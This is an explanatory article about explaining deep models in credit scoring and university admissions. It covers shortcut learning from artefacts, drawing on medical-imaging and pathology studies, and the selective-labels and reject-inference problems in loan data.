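# Explaining deep models in credit scoring and admissions: artefact learning, failure in deployment and unexplained refusals

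## Scoring people with deep models, and what an explanation is

Credit scoring uses a person's records to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Universities do something similar when they rate applicants on grades, test results and essays. Many lenders adopted automated scoring in the 1970s and 1980s, using fairly simple statistical formulas. Some lenders and universities now also use models that learn far more complicated rules from past cases. One such model, the deep neural network, passes its inputs through several layers of calculation that even its builders find hard to follow. Researchers in explainable AI try to work out why such a model produced a given output. People disagree about how much these explanations help, and whom they help.

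Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's application for a car loan. She missed two card payments in the past year, and her card balances are close to their limits. She would want to know whether the records are correct, which of them counted against her, and what she could change before she applies again. Now suppose a university rejects a student after a language model gave his essay a low rating. He can no longer change the essay. He would want to know whether the rating decided the outcome, whether a person also read the essay, and whether the rating depended on his argument or on something incidental, such as the essay's length.

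### From a score to a decision

A scoring model is a function that takes the recorded facts about an applicant, x, and returns a number, p = f(x). In lending, p is usually the probability of default, and somebody has to define default before a model can estimate it. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the American non-profit research centre FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) counted a default if, within twelve months of opening an account, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt, repossessed the goods or began foreclosure. An essay rating does not correspond to any such event. The usual standard is the rating that human readers gave to earlier essays, so a model can reproduce those readers' habits along with their judgement.

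To turn p into a decision, the lender sets a threshold, t, and approves applicants whose p falls below it. Many lenders first convert p into points, with more points for lower risk. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with US banks, gives the example of a lender that approves everyone at 700 points or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further into the cases between. The lender may also use the score to set the interest rate or the credit limit. Lenders often add fixed rules and human review, so a correct explanation of the score may not fully explain a refusal. A selective university has a limited number of places, so its threshold depends on the strength of the other applicants, and a rating that wins a place one year may fall short the next.

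### Scorecards, boosted trees and deep networks

The traditional points scorecard rests on logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

In an invented scorecard, b₀ is −5, each payment missed in the past year adds 0.7, and the share of the credit limit in use has a weight of 1.0. The woman who wants the car loan has missed two payments and uses 90% of her limit. Her total is −5 + 1.4 + 0.9 = −2.7, which corresponds to a default probability of about 6.3%. A lender with a 3% threshold refuses her. The lender would still refuse her if she had missed one payment (3.2%), but would approve the loan if she had missed none (1.6%).

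Anyone who has the three weights can do this calculation on paper and get both common forms of explanation from it. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of one output, here 1.4 for the missed payments and 0.9 for the heavy use of credit. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, here having no missed payments. An interpretable model is one simple enough for people to read and check its whole calculation. But scorecards are less transparent than they look. FinRegLab points out that developers often choose one or two inputs from a group of near-duplicates, such as several slightly different measures of a person's highest card limit, without knowing what risk each one captures, and seldom document the inputs they left out.

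Boosted trees replace the scorecard's single list of weights with many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of splits, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment recently and, if so, on what sort of account. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, can generate thousands of trees for one model. This makes the model more flexible than a scorecard. A recent missed payment on a card that the borrower hardly uses may point to much less risk than one on a card in constant use, and people who make moderate use of their credit may be safer than both those who never touch it and those who have nearly run out. A plain scorecard gives a missed payment the same weight in every file unless a developer anticipates the exception and adds it by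 hand. In a boosted model the weight depends on the rest of the file, so nobody can look up how much the missed payments lowered an applicant's score.

A deep network goes further. In a network with two intermediate layers the calculation is

h₁ = g(W₁x + c₁),  h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + c₂),  p = σ(w·h₂ + c₃)

Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function, g, to them. The last step, σ, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The intermediate numbers, h₁ and h₂, are latent features, which are unnamed combinations of inputs learned in training. Some lenders limit the number of layers, or the number of inputs to any one latent feature, to keep the model simple enough to inspect.

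Deep networks can also take in less processed data than the older models. Scorecards and trees generally work on columns that people have prepared. In the data that Zhao and Cochran used, a data company had sorted bank transactions into 64 categories, and the analysts computed summary measures from these before fitting any model. A network can take the ordered list of transactions, and a language model (a very large network trained on text) can take a whole essay. Nobody then has to decide in advance which aspects of the material count, so the model can use any of them.

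### Which models lenders and universities use

Logistic regression remains the most common traditional method for consumer-loan scorecards, and XGBoost is the usual machine-learning alternative. Zhao and Cochran built both kinds of model from the same credit records and compared them on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Logistic regression scored 0.865 and XGBoost 0.883. In a simulation with a 3% threshold, switching to XGBoost raised the share of applicants approved from 65.2% to 67.7% and reduced the number of approved applicants who later defaulted by at least 9%. Their sample leaned towards people with good scores and higher incomes, so the gain for people with little credit history is less certain.

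Large banks and financial-technology firms were the first to adopt machine learning. FinRegLab reports that uncertainty about what regulators expect has held back smaller and mid-sized banks especially. Some lenders use machine learning only to reconsider applicants whom a traditional model has declined. Worldwide, 54% of the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) had AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond.

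In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), boosted models made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, and transformers, the type of network behind language models, made up 10%. Those shares cover every use from fraud detection to office work, so they give only a rough idea of the models used in lending. By 2026, generative AI, which produces text or images, accounted for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys.

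Little of this growth seems to have reached lending decisions. Operations and IT are the largest area of use, and fewer than 10% of respondents used or planned to use AI agents for steps such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments. In the United States, FinRegLab finds that banks do not widely use generative models for underwriting because they doubt they can manage the risks. There is even less evidence on networks that work directly from raw transaction histories, and public figures do not show how many lenders rely on them. For now, a lender that refuses a borrower is therefore more likely to have used a scorecard or boosted trees than a deep network.

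The refused student's case is different because essays are text, and language models are the obvious tool for them. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions departments across the United States turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts, including those at Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology. Helping to read an application falls well short of deciding it, and universities have no surveys comparable to the financial regulators' to show how much the ratings affect decisions.

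### Training, testing and change

Developers train a model by giving a learning program past cases with known outcomes. The program adjusts the numbers inside f until the outputs are close to those outcomes. A good fit to the training cases is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, since a large model can nearly memorise its training cases. Developers therefore run a held-out test, in which they try the finished model on cases from the same collection that they kept out of training. An external test uses data from another place, period or population.

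Zhao and Cochran's loans all dated from April 2018 to March 2019. They had no comparable sample from another stable period because the pandemic had disrupted the years that followed, so they held out the loans from certain months and tested on those. Such a test can show that a model has learned more than its training examples, but not how it would perform in a recession.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. It may come from an economic shock or a change in who applies. One source of shift is inherent to lending, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it accepted, but its model must score everyone who applies. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Universities face much the same problem, since they never see how the students they rejected would have done.

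A held-out test can also fail to reveal that a model relies on an artefact, a feature that correlates with the right answer only because of how people collected or recorded the data. The held-out cases usually contain the same artefact as the training cases, so a model that relies on it will score well on both.

### Opacity and accountability

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy, where a company hides its formula from competitors or from applicants who would game it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code or equations even when a company publishes them. The third is scale. Burrell used a small network for recognising handwritten digits to show that its inner units need not correspond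 to anything a person would look for, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop. When a model has thousands of inputs, even an expert with complete access may be unable to explain a particular result.

Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure would help a borrower whose lender will not show her a ten-line scorecard, but it does not make a large model easier to understand. A published network can still be opaque even to the engineer who built it. Within firms, the sources of opacity occur together. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed to understand it completely. The main cause of partial understanding was the use of models bought from outside suppliers.

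Opacity makes accountability harder. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Here the actor is the lender or the university, since a model cannot justify itself. The forum may be a regulator, a court or an appeals panel. An explanation helps only with the first part of this relationship, in which the actor explains and justifies its conduct. A bank that gives a borrower a good reason for its decision but nowhere to contest it is still not accountable to her in this sense.

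The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found in October 2026 that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, and so had no clear way to challenge decisions when risks emerged. Regulators and firms also disagree about who should be responsible. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution that uses the AI, but only 18% of firms did. Firms more often preferred to decide case by case.

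### The two jobs of an explanation

Explanations serve two purposes. The first is to tell a refused applicant why the decision went against her. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must by law send an adverse action notice. The notice usually includes a few reason codes, which are short standard phrases that each name a factor that lowered the score. It can help her correct an error in her file, improve her position or recognise possible discrimination. It concerns one person and has to be short and in plain words.

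Developers and regulators need to know whether the model works for the right reasons. They look for patterns across thousands of decisions, including the approvals, which nobody complains about. Bank supervisors in the United States ask whether the relationships a model relies on are "conceptually sound". An explanation for these readers can be long and technical, but one that covers a single case is of limited use. According to the Bank of England, 81% of the British firms that used AI in 2024 applied some explanation method. The most common method was a general ranking of inputs by importance, which is more useful to developers than to applicants.

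Both jobs require a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually moved the model's output, but a faithful explanation can be useful for one job and not the other. Suppose the university correctly tells the student that his essay would have passed had it been 200 words longer. This is nearly worthless as a reason for refusing him, because the essay was never meant to test length. It is valuable to the developer, however, because it suggests that the model has been using word count. Conversely, "two missed payments" may be an accurate and useful reason for one borrower but not show the developer that the model relies on an artefact in the files of many others.

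There are four views on what to do about such models. Some people hold that lenders and universities owe every refused applicant a reason, however accurate the model is. Others value explanations mainly for finding faults that ordinary tests miss. A third, more radical group would use only interpretable models where the stakes are high, so that there is no opaque model to explain. Sceptics of all three views would put the effort into testing, because they think that testing a model on new people, places and periods protects applicants better than explaining how it works.

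## How a model passes laboratory tests by relying on an artefact

Developers choose the past cases, the labels (the recorded right answers) and a measure of error, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce that error. None of these choices specifies which features of a case should count, so a model can come to depend on an artefact, such as the scanner that produced an X-ray, and still do well on every test its developers run before release. The best-documented examples come from medical imaging, because researchers can check whether a model still works on images from another hospital.

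### Why training rewards an artefact

Training repeats one short cycle many times. The program computes the model's output for some cases, compares it with the labels, and shifts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a logistic model whose inputs take the values +1 and −1, the shift in the weight w on an input x is

change in w = η(y − p)x

where y is the label (1 or 0), p is the model's current probability and η is a small step size. The weight grows if its input tends to match the label, and it grows faster if the match is closer. The formula has no term for the reason behind the match. A deep network applies the same principle to millions of weights, including the ones that form its latent features, so it can also pick up an artefact that nobody ever listed as an input.

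The data usually contain genuine evidence too, and a model could use only that. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of this research, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why models often rely on artefacts. The labels give the right answer but not the way to reach it. If developers train a model to separate waterbirds from landbirds, water in the background can predict the label as well as the bird itself can. Training also tends to favour simpler and less noisy patterns. Very large models are especially prone to relying on artefacts because they can memorise the few training cases in which the artefact gives the wrong answer.

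The survey separates patterns that exist in the world from patterns that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds, so the link between water and waterbirds exists in the world. But if every waterbird picture in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird comes from how the pictures were collected. Only the signature is an artefact in the strict sense, although a model can go wrong by relying on either the signature or the water.

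### A worked example

Take an invented collection with equal numbers of borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid. A genuine signal in the files matches the label 80% of the time, and an artefact matches it 95% of the time. Within each class the two go wrong independently. A thousand cases then divide like this:

| | Artefact right | Artefact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal right** | 760 | 40 |
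| **Signal wrong** | 190 | 10 |

The best weight for each piece of evidence is the logarithm of its odds of being right. For the signal this is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and for the artefact it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If both point to default, the model adds the weights, which gives a probability of default of about 99%. If they conflict, the model follows the artefact because its weight is larger. The difference of 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55 corresponds to a probability of about 83% that the artefact is right. This matches the table, where the artefact is right in 190 of the 230 conflicts.

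The best combined rule therefore follows the artefact whenever the two disagree. It gets 950 of the 1,000 cases right, the same number as the artefact alone, and the genuine signal affects only how confident the model is. Training moves towards this rule from the first step, when every p is still 0.5 and the average push on the artefact's weight is one and a half times the push on the signal's.

Suppose the lender replaces the software that produced the artefact. The feature still appears in the files, but it now matches the label only half the time. The combined rule still follows it, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, no better than chance. A model that used only the genuine signal would have scored 80% both before and after the change. The failing model's outputs would not show this drop, because the probability it assigned to its answers would still average about 91%.

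This collapse depends on the artefact being stronger than the genuine signal. If the artefact matched the label 75% of the time, its weight would be 1.10, the model would follow the signal whenever the two conflicted, and the change would not affect its yes-or-no answers. The probabilities would still be wrong, which matters to a lender that compares them with a 3% threshold. Real models also use many genuine signals, which together may outweigh an artefact, so accuracy need not fall as far as it does here.

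### What a held-out test misses

In the example, the artefact also matches the label about 95% of the time in any test set drawn at random from the collection. The combined rule scores about 95% on that test set, while the signal alone scores about 80%, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score picks the one that will fail. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the 95%.

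In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule like this, which performs well on standard benchmarks but fails in more demanding conditions, such as real use. As a simple example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer indicated shape, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by where they were.

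A model could also have passed the first test by using shape, as most people would, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with the original layout can show which of the three rules a network has learned. A held-out test detects overfitting, in which a model memorises its training cases, but this is a different fault from relying on an artefact.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named the wider problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out cases but behave differently in use. The models may differ only in the random numbers that set their starting weights. If the invented loan data contained a second genuine signal that matched the label 95% of the time, a model relying on it would get the same laboratory score as one relying on the artefact, but would still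 score 95% after the software changed. A developer could not tell from the test scores which model to choose.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that data alone rarely constrain a model enough, and that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts. The design of the model can matter more. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used position as a shortcut in their example, but this protection depends on knowing beforehand that position is irrelevant.

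### X-rays that reveal their hospital

The best-known medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a deep learning model on X-rays from the first two and kept those from Indiana for an external test. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

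Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. When Zech and colleagues tested their network on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

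They then trained another network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

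This evidence does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital, so the researchers varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. The groups differed only in the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out test | AUC, Indiana |
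|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced group produced the lowest held-out score and the highest score on the external images from Indiana, where the model with the best held-out score did worst. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, and the uncertainty ranges of the best and worst models there overlap. The gap between held-out and Indiana scores is better supported and was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups.

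The original model had learned something about pneumonia. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was, if anything, higher than those of the networks trained on the NIH data alone (0.725) or the Mount Sinai data alone (0.756). Later accounts have made it sound worse than it was. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, write that it predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The main harm of the artefact was to greatly inflate the laboratory score. Zech and colleagues also found a significant drop between hospitals in only three of the five comparisons they made without adjusting the rates.

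A model can rely on an artefact even if it is used only at the hospital where it was trained. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

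An external test exposes a misleading pattern only if the pattern is weaker or absent in the new data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A model that detects tubes might pass a test at any hospital that treats the condition the same way, but it would miss the untreated patient in the emergency department, who needs the diagnosis most. Zech and colleagues raise this as a risk that ordinary medical practice creates.

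### Ink beside a mole

Artefacts can also affect a product that has already passed regulatory review. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, examined a deep network for recognising melanoma that was approved as a medical device in the European market. They tested how the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin affected the network's results, using three sets of images of 130 moles or melanomas each. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and made it flag more harmless moles as cancer, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports.

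This is probably because doctors mark the moles they find suspicious, so ink and melanoma tend to occur together in the training images. The ink is visible, so a clinic that knows about the problem can avoid it by photographing the mole before anyone draws on the skin. In the X-ray case, the traces that identify a hospital are spread across the whole image, and no such simple precaution would remove them.

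### Hospital signatures in newer models

These studies tested networks trained for one task. Pathologists now increasingly work with foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, mostly without labels, for others to adapt to particular diagnoses. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models still pick up the quirks of individual laboratories, even though their training images come from many patients and often from many laboratories.

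de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 small image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar patches should receive similar lists. The researchers fitted a simple logistic regression to the embeddings and tried to predict both facts about each patch. They could name the centre with 93–99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 69–83%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some patches contain too little tissue structure to identify the cancer, whereas every patch carries its laboratory's stain.

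For their second measure, which is harder to dismiss, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings to each patch. They then divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. A result above 1 means that biology influences similarity more than the centre does. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. In another, Phikon-v2, when a patch received the wrong diagnosis, the most similar patch with that label came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. The figure would have been 20% if the centre had made no difference.

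An embedding can still contain the hospital's signature without any diagnosis depending on it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether diagnoses depend on it in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, using a design close to the invented loan example. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of six foundation models, using four sets of skin, breast and lung cancer slides, each from two hospitals. In the training slides, they raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in five steps, from none to the maximum, while keeping the number of slides fixed. In the test slides, the hospital was always unrelated to the diagnosis, so any decline in performance had to come from the classifiers relying on the hospital's signature.

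Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, across models and data sets, but the size of the fall varied greatly. On one set of breast cancer slides, the two models trained on both images and text averaged 86–91% across the five levels of correlation. The other four averaged 59–67%, where guessing would give 50%. Virchow2 was among those four, despite having done best on the measure that de Jong and colleagues devised. The set had only 204 slides, and a low average can also mean that the task was hard for a model to begin with. Even so, the experiment shows that the signature can affect a model's diagnosis when the two are correlated in the training data.

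Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more training data will solve this problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, describes Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 foundation models, in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though none was fully robust. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) concludes from other evaluations that the hospital and scanner outweigh biology whatever the size of the model or its training data. Both findings can be true, since more training data can generally help even if every model still carries a strong signature of the hospital and scanner.

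The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive that many of these studies use, holds tissue from more than 140 institutions. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognises the visual traces of a site code can therefore identify the cancer type from them. Adding more slides collected in this way would preserve the artefact.

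Simple corrections have had mixed results. Adjusting the colours of the images removes only part of the signature, since *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that staining differences do not fully account for it. When Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard statistical method for removing differences between sites, their overall score fell in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and data set. De Jong and colleagues plausibly suggest that, because hospitals see different patients, the features that identify a hospital overlap with those that bear on disease, so removing one damages the other.

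More targeted retraining looks better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a method that uses images of the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners to train a model to give matching spots similar embeddings, whatever the stain or scanner. All seven foundation models scored higher on Kömen and colleagues' robustness benchmark, where 1 is perfect. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and most of the others ended close to 0.9. The researchers also used this benchmark to decide when to stop training, so the gains on it may be somewhat inflated.

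The retraining also illustrates underspecification. It changed each model's average accuracy in identifying tissue classes on that benchmark by at most half a percentage point, but it changed robustness a great deal. Accuracy alone would barely distinguish the old Phikon-v2 from the new one.

Another result cited there is more directly relevant to lending. When researchers scanned the same slides on different machines, the models' AUC stayed nearly the same but their predicted probabilities shifted. AUC measures only ranking, so a patient or a borrower can keep the same rank and still cross a fixed threshold.

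### From images to decisions about people

The same training rule applies to data other than images. Steinmann and colleagues cite a factory model that predicted the quality of sheet metal parts from production speed when it should have used the forces on the metal. They also cite text classifiers that labelled passages as positive or negative partly from stop words, such as "the" and "of". A model trained on credit files or essays will likewise use whatever matches its labels, and a held-out test will again fail to show whether the match is an artefact.

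Image studies cannot establish how often this happens in lending or admissions. Zech and colleagues worked with hospitals whose recorded rates of pneumonia differed almost thirtyfold, and Carretero and colleagues created their correlations on purpose. Such studies are useful for demonstrating a mechanism but not for estimating how common it is. An X-ray also has thousands of pixels that nobody has screened, whereas a scorecard has a short list of columns that people prepared, so there are fewer places where an artefact could go unnoticed. A network that reads raw transactions or whole essays is closer to the X-ray case. Loan files have their own artefacts, which come from how lenders and credit bureaus record data.

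People also agree more easily on what counts as an artefact in medicine than in credit scoring or admissions. No radiologist thinks that a metal token is evidence of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and people disagree about it when a model judges applicants. If an essay model favours long essays, that may be a quirk of the essay collection or a habit of the human readers whose ratings the model copies. If it is the readers' habit, the university has as much reason to complain about them as about its model.

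Selective labels also make the fault harder to find, because they prevent a lender from assembling a complete test set in which the suspected artefact is unrelated to the outcome. Zech and colleagues had a label for every X-ray in the Indiana data, including those that their network ranked as low risk. A mistaken alarm about a mole usually leads to a biopsy, which shows that the mole was harmless, but a mistaken refusal of a loan produces no such evidence. The applicant's file looks the same as that of someone who would have defaulted.

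## Artefacts in lending records

Artefacts in tables of loan records also have four main sources. Lenders have no outcomes for the people they refused, a problem known as selective labels. Staff or software may fill in some fields after a loan has gone bad. The records come from a particular period, which may have had unusual conditions. Some columns are proxies for an applicant's race or neighbourhood.

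### A branch that looks safe

A hypothetical lender takes applications at a branch and online. A loan officer interviews the branch applicants and rejects 300 of them, including 92 who would have defaulted. The lender approves every online applicant.

| | Applicants | Would default | Loans made | Defaults on those loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Branch** | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 700 | 28 (4%) |
| **Online** | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

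The lender trains a model on the 1,700 loans. If the place of application is the only input, a logistic regression gives "branch" a weight of ln(28/672) − ln(100/900) = −0.98, which cuts the predicted odds of default by more than 60%. The correct weight for all applicants would be about +0.20, because people who apply at the branch are slightly riskier.

A held-out test supports the model. A random fifth of the loans would include about 140 from the branch, with five or six defaults, and about 200 from online, with about 20 defaults. These results match the predicted rates of 4% and 10%, so the lender replaces the officer with the model. The model predicts 40 defaults among the next 1,000 branch applicants, but 120 default.

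The model attributes to the branch a result that came from the officer's work. Similarly, a medical model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them extra care.

The mistake depends on the officer knowing something that is missing from the file. If she rejected people only for missed payments recorded in the file, a model could allow for them. But she may ask whether an applicant is about to lose his job and never write down the answer. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) includes this in its definition of selective labels, in which the decision that reveals an outcome depends on both recorded and unrecorded features.

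Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if the recorded data fully account for which ones are missing, and "missing not at random" if something unrecorded also played a part. A lender's missing outcomes are close to missing at random if it always follows one documented scorecard, but they move towards missing not at random each time staff override the scorecard for reasons they do not record.

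### How much the accepted applicants differ

A lender can measure the distortion directly only by making loans that it would normally refuse. Monedo, a financial-technology company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these loans with 39,579 that the company had approved in the usual way. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the usual loans and 66% of the random ones. Three of the researchers worked at Monedo at the time.

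The researchers then trained models on the usual loans and tested them on other usual loans. The AUC from this test differed from the AUC on the random sample by about 0.12 on average. Zhao and Cochran found a difference of only 0.018 between logistic regression and XGBoost, so an error of about 0.12 could easily hide which of two models is better.

Monedo's business was unusually risky, and it accepted only 20–40% of applicants. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the distortion shrinks as a lender accepts more applicants, so a bank that approves most of them should see a smaller gap.

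Some applicants are so unlike the accepted ones that the data contain no evidence of how they would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, none of them to the 46% of applicants with a recorded credit score below 660. Any estimate of how those people would have repaid is an extrapolation from people with better scores.

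The LendingClub files also record accepted and refused applicants differently. The amount on an issued loan may have been cut by the credit department, while the amount on a refused application is what the person asked for. The files give a credit score for refused applicants but only the midpoint of a score band for borrowers. If a developer merged the two files, a model might recognise a refused applicant by the format of the entries, much as Zech and colleagues' network recognised a hospital.

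### Reject inference

Reject inference is the attempt to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, so that a lender can include them when training or testing a model. The crudest method labels them all as defaulters. Another trains a model on the accepted loans and uses its predictions as labels for the refused. A variant called parceling raises those predicted default rates by a margin the analyst chooses. Lenders may also use a refused person's payment record elsewhere as a stand-in. Using credit bureau records, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia found in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* that ignoring refused applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy.

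Each method needs an assumption about the refused applicants, whose outcomes are missing. The invented branch had 300 of them. If they would have defaulted at the same 4% rate as the accepted applicants, the overall default rate would be 4%. If they were twice as risky, it would be 5.2%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 2.8%, if none of them would have defaulted, to 32.8%, if all of them would have. The 700 known outcomes are equally consistent with every figure in that range. To arrive at the true 12%, an analyst would have to assume that refused applicants were nearly eight times as risky as accepted ones. No held-out test could confirm this assumption, because the test contains only accepted applicants.

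The range can be even wider in real data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61%. The study concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when lenders repeatedly retrain models on inferred outcomes, accuracy can rise while recall (the share of true cases that a model detects) collapses.

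One response is to state the assumption openly and report a range of answers. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) did this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, using data from a large Australian lender. When they varied how much unrecorded factors could matter, both the predicted default risks and the comparison of credit scores between groups changed meaningfully. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the decision-maker saw information that is not in the file.

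Because Monedo had made loans at random, Kozodoi and colleagues could check nine corrections against real outcomes. Only four did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Labelling all refused applicants as defaulters reduced the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which adds only those who are neither too similar to the accepted applicants nor too different from them, raised it from 0.798 to 0.817. They describe the potential of reject inference as modest, but *Combating Sampling Bias* reports that a related method increased approvals by up to 8.8% at a similar default rate, based on experiments and early use in production.

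Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from correcting a scorecard's evaluation than its training. They used an earlier scorecard to give each refused applicant a probability of default, drew outcomes at random from those probabilities many times, and averaged the results for accepted and refused applicants combined. This reduced the error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method relies on the earlier scorecard's estimates for people it had turned down, but in simulations, using even a poor scorecard gave a better estimate than leaving those people out.

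### Fields that reveal the outcome

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information that the lender could not have had when it made the decision. For example, if a file includes the fee for collecting a debt after the lender wrote it off, a model will learn that a fee means default. New applicants have no loan and therefore no fee, so the model will rate them all as safer than they are. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) describes removing this field from LendingClub's data, along with the date and amount of the last payment.

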